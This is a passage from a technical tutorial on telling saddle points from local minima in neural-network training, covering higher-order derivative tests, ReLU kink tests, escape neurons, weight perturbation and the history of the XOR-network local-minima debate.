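
*Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) also traces singular Hessians to neurons with zero weights and to pairs of neurons with equal weights. These zero eigenvalues need a closer look because changing an unused or duplicated neuron may lower the loss.

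The next test uses third derivatives. If the loss has zero curvature but a nonzero third derivative along a direction u, it falls along either u or −u. For example, y³ − 3x²y has a zero Hessian at the origin but falls along the negative y-axis. Anandkumar and Ge prove that all the zero-curvature directions can be checked this way in polynomial time.

A saddle can still pass this test. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, give the example y² − x²y. The function does not initially fall along any straight line from the origin, but along the parabola y = x²/2 it equals −x⁴/4, so the origin is not a minimum.

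For polynomials of degree three, Ahmadi and Zhang found a complete test that runs in polynomial time. A point is a local minimum exactly when three conditions hold:

- The gradient is zero.
- The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.
- The gradient of the cubic terms vanishes at every vector that the Hessian maps to zero.

In the example, the Hessian at the origin maps (1, 0) to zero, but the cubic term −x²y has gradient (0, −1) at (1, 0), so the third condition fails.

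For polynomials of degree four or higher, the problem is strongly NP-hard, and the three conditions no longer work. The function x⁴ + (x² + y)² violates the third one at the origin, although the origin is its minimum. Even the loss of a linear network with two weights, ½(1 − aw)², has degree four. The hardness result is about the worst case, so a particular loss may still be easy to classify.

A practical test for a single zero-curvature direction is to hold the displacement along it fixed and minimise the loss over all the other directions. For y² − x²y with x held at 0.1, the best y is 0.005, and the function falls from 0 at the origin to −0.000025. If several such directions remain, their combinations need testing too, and the computation required grows quickly.

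### Step 5: Deal with ReLU kinks

Runs often stop close to kinks. Yun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer 280 times, each for 200,000 steps of full-batch Adam, in settings where the final loss stayed well above zero. They counted the cases in which a neuron's weighted sum on an example was within 10⁻⁵ of zero. They found 36 such cases on average with one hidden neuron, 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, and more than 1,000 with ten neurons, 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples.

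The gradient need not shrink near a kink. For example, the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 however close x is to the minimum. A first test is therefore whether some weighted average of the slopes on the different sides is zero. Both |x| and −|x| pass this test at zero, but −|x| has a maximum there, so Yun and colleagues also check that the loss does not slope downward in any direction. M examples at the kink can create 2^M regions, but Yun and colleagues prove that checking 2M directions is enough. They then apply a second-order test.

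Their algorithm works only at points exactly on a kink, and runs almost never stop at one. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) extends the slope tests to points near a kink in networks with one hidden layer. This method identifies which examples belong on the kink, moves the weights slightly to put those examples there, and runs the test at the new point. It gives the right answer if the run has come close enough to a stationary point and a regularity condition holds. Tian and So also prove that even an approximate slope test is co-NP-hard for general piecewise linear functions, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist for them.

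For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared error, the escape neurons of Wu and colleagues give a simpler criterion. Take a hidden neuron with input weights w and output weights hⱼ at a stationary point. Choose a direction v perpendicular to w, or any direction if w is zero, and move the input weights a tiny distance along v. Now define

Dⱼ(v) = Σ eₖⱼ (xₖ·v),

where eₖⱼ is output j minus the right answer on example k, and the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active after the move. The slope of the loss along v is Σⱼ hⱼDⱼ(v). The neuron is an escape neuron if, for some v, this slope is zero but at least one Dⱼ(v) is not. The move then costs nothing to first order, and after it, changing the output weight hⱼ in the right direction lowers the loss.

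Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is always a local minimum. If the network has only one output, the converse also holds, so any escape neuron rules out a local minimum. The slope in that case is hD(v), where h is the neuron's output weight. When D(v) is nonzero, the slope can be zero only if h is zero, so only neurons with an output weight of exactly zero need checking.

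With several outputs, the terms in the slope can cancel. If a neuron's output weights are both 1 and its D values are 2 and −2, the slope is zero and the neuron is an escape neuron, even though neither output weight is zero. Such a point may be a saddle or a minimum. Wu and colleagues expect such minima to be rare but have not proved it.

The criterion also shows how hard a saddle is to leave. In a network with one output, every saddle has a straight path along which the loss falls with the square of the distance, as it does at a strict saddle.

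A real run only comes near stationary points, so the neurons to look for are those with very small weights that are active on some examples. In the run with three plateaus described earlier, Wu and colleagues found two groups of such neurons on the first plateau, one on the second and none on the third, which was the local minimum. Dead neurons do not count, because a tiny change in their weights leaves them dead.

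### Step 6: Perturb the weights and resume training

One test is to save the weights, add a small random displacement to them, and resume full-batch training. The first displacement is, say, one millionth as long as the weight vector, and each repeat uses one ten times longer, up to a tenth of the weight vector's length. The test covers many random directions at each size, as well as both directions along the lowest-curvature vector from step 2. One copy continues training without a displacement for comparison.

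Each copy needs enough time. Near a strict saddle with curvature −0.01, this can mean well over 100,000 steps at a step size of 0.01.

Comparing the loss immediately before and after a kick is not enough to tell a saddle from a minimum. For the function y² − x²y, only about one in 300 random kicks of length 0.01 from the origin lands at a lower value. But gradient flow from almost any kicked point moves towards the parabola y = x²/2 and then follows it down, although this takes at least 5,000 time units.

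| What the run does | Usual meaning | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| leaves after any tiny kick | strict saddle | If the copy without a kick leaves too, the run had not converged. If the step size is too large, a run can leave even a minimum. |
| leaves only after kicks above a certain size | local minimum with a basin of roughly that size | A non-strict saddle looks the same if the wait after small kicks is too short. In high dimensions, random kicks can miss a nearby way out, so the basin looks larger than it is. |
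| drifts to other weights with equal loss | flat minimum or harmless symmetry | The flat region may have an exit farther along. A kick from a saddle can also land the run on a flat minimum with the same loss. |

If none of n random kicks leads to a lower loss, the share of directions that would is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 failed kicks, up to 3% of directions could therefore still lead to a lower loss. The guarantees for perturbed gradient descent cover only strict saddles, so at other points this step provides evidence but can't prove which kind of point it is.

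### Step 7: Train again from other starts

If another run of the same network on the same data reaches a lower loss, the first run did not end at a global minimum. The comparison does not show whether it ended at a saddle or at a spurious minimum. If 20 new runs all fail to reach a lower loss, the chance of a given run doing so is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence.

A useful test is to change the initialisation scale as well as the random seed. Wu and colleagues repeated their three-plateau run with the same starting directions but raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.75 × 10⁻⁴. Four groups of active neurons formed instead of two, and the loss reached zero. The network could therefore fit the data, and the tiny starting weights had prevented it from doing so in the first run.

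A network may be able to reach a lower loss even if training fails from every start. On Boursier and Flammarion's three-example data, for instance, small dominated or balanced initializations all lead to the same straight line. In a regression problem, a final loss that exactly matches that of the best constant fit suggests that the neurons are all dead, while an exact match with the best linear fit suggests that they all act as linear neurons.

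### The one-neuron network as a test case

The one-neuron network has two bad end points, both with a loss of ½. From (a, w) = (−0.4, 0.4), gradient flow approaches the saddle at (0, 0). From (−0.5, 0.3), gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 ends at the spurious local minimum (−0.385, −0.022).

| Test | Run near (0, 0) | Run at (−0.385, −0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.0035 at time 5, still shrinking | exactly zero |
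| Hessian eigenvalues | about 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| certificate | fails because λ is negative | fails because λ is zero |
| escape neuron at the stationary point | yes | no |
| tiny random kicks from the stationary point | 3/8 lead to the solution | none lead to the solution |

At the second point, all higher derivatives are also zero, so derivative tests are inconclusive. But the neuron stays inactive unless w rises by at least 0.022, so the loss is constant within that distance, which makes the point a local minimum.

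Gradient flow would stop exactly on the kink, at (−0.4, 0), where the escape-neuron test can distinguish a local minimum from a saddle. For a small increase in w, D is −1 at both (−0.4, 0) and (0, 0). The slope hD is 0.4 at (−0.4, 0) but zero at (0, 0), so only the saddle at (0, 0) has an escape neuron.

Skipping the gradient check could lead to the wrong answer. Just before the neuron dies, gradient flow passes through about (−0.4001, 0.01), where the Hessian has eigenvalues of −0.93 and 1.09. Their opposite signs alone would suggest a saddle, but the run is about to end at a local minimum. The gradient there is about 0.40, so the run has not yet reached a stationary point.

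A single kick can mislead too, since most tiny kicks from the saddle kill the neuron and leave the loss at ½. The probability that 20 tiny kicks from the saddle in independent directions all fail is below 0.01%. From the local minimum at (−0.385, −0.022), every kick shorter than 0.288 fails.

### How researchers misdiagnosed the XOR network

The XOR (exclusive or) function of two binary inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The standard small network for it has two hidden neurons, one output and nine weights. Its neurons use the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training often fails, and for years researchers disagreed about whether local minima were the cause.

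*Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) reviews the early claims that the XOR network has spurious local minima. Rumelhart and others suggested this in 1986 from experiments. In 1991, Hirose and others reported that training always failed from starting weights within ±0.05, never failed from weights within ±0.5 or ±1, and failed half the time from weights within ±5. They concluded that there was a local minimum around zero. Lisboa and Perantonis published five examples of supposed minima the same year.

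Bland objects that some authors call any place a local minimum if training does not leave it within a fixed number of steps. He ran gradient descent from 2,744 starting points, one for each combination of logical functions that the three neurons can represent. About 85% of the runs failed, but a search from each of their end points found a path to a solution along which the error kept falling. These paths were usually curved, and those from flat regions started almost level. Gradient descent instead moved in the steepest direction and soon nearly stopped.

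The five published minima also had such paths. Training for 100,000 more steps from the first one barely changed the weights and left the error above 0.5, yet descending paths led from it to two different solutions. Bland's search moved in small jumps, which could in principle cross a narrow barrier. His target outputs also differed slightly from those of Lisboa and Perantonis, so he did not test exactly the same loss.

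Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, then proved that the network has none by studying the paths along which training could escape a supposed minimum. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, did find regions of local minima where at least one hidden neuron is saturated, with its output at the limit of 0 or 1, for two or more of the four inputs. But they concluded that a strictly descending path leads from every finite setting of the weights to zero error, so these minima can lie only at infinite weights.

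Rounding can make such a minimum appear at finite weights. The sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17 in single precision or about 37 in double precision. The computed gradient through the neuron is then zero, although the true gradient is not. This fits Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers's remark that experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima".

The answer also depends on the size of the network. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996) proves that in an XOR network with one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, all stationary points with nonzero error are saddles. *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (1999), by the same two researchers, shows that a network with three hidden neurons does have a region of local minima with nonzero error. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural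 Networks* (2018), Mehta, Zhao and colleagues found that as hidden neurons are added, the numbers of local minima and of saddles with a single downhill direction both grow rapidly, but the number of these saddles grows faster.
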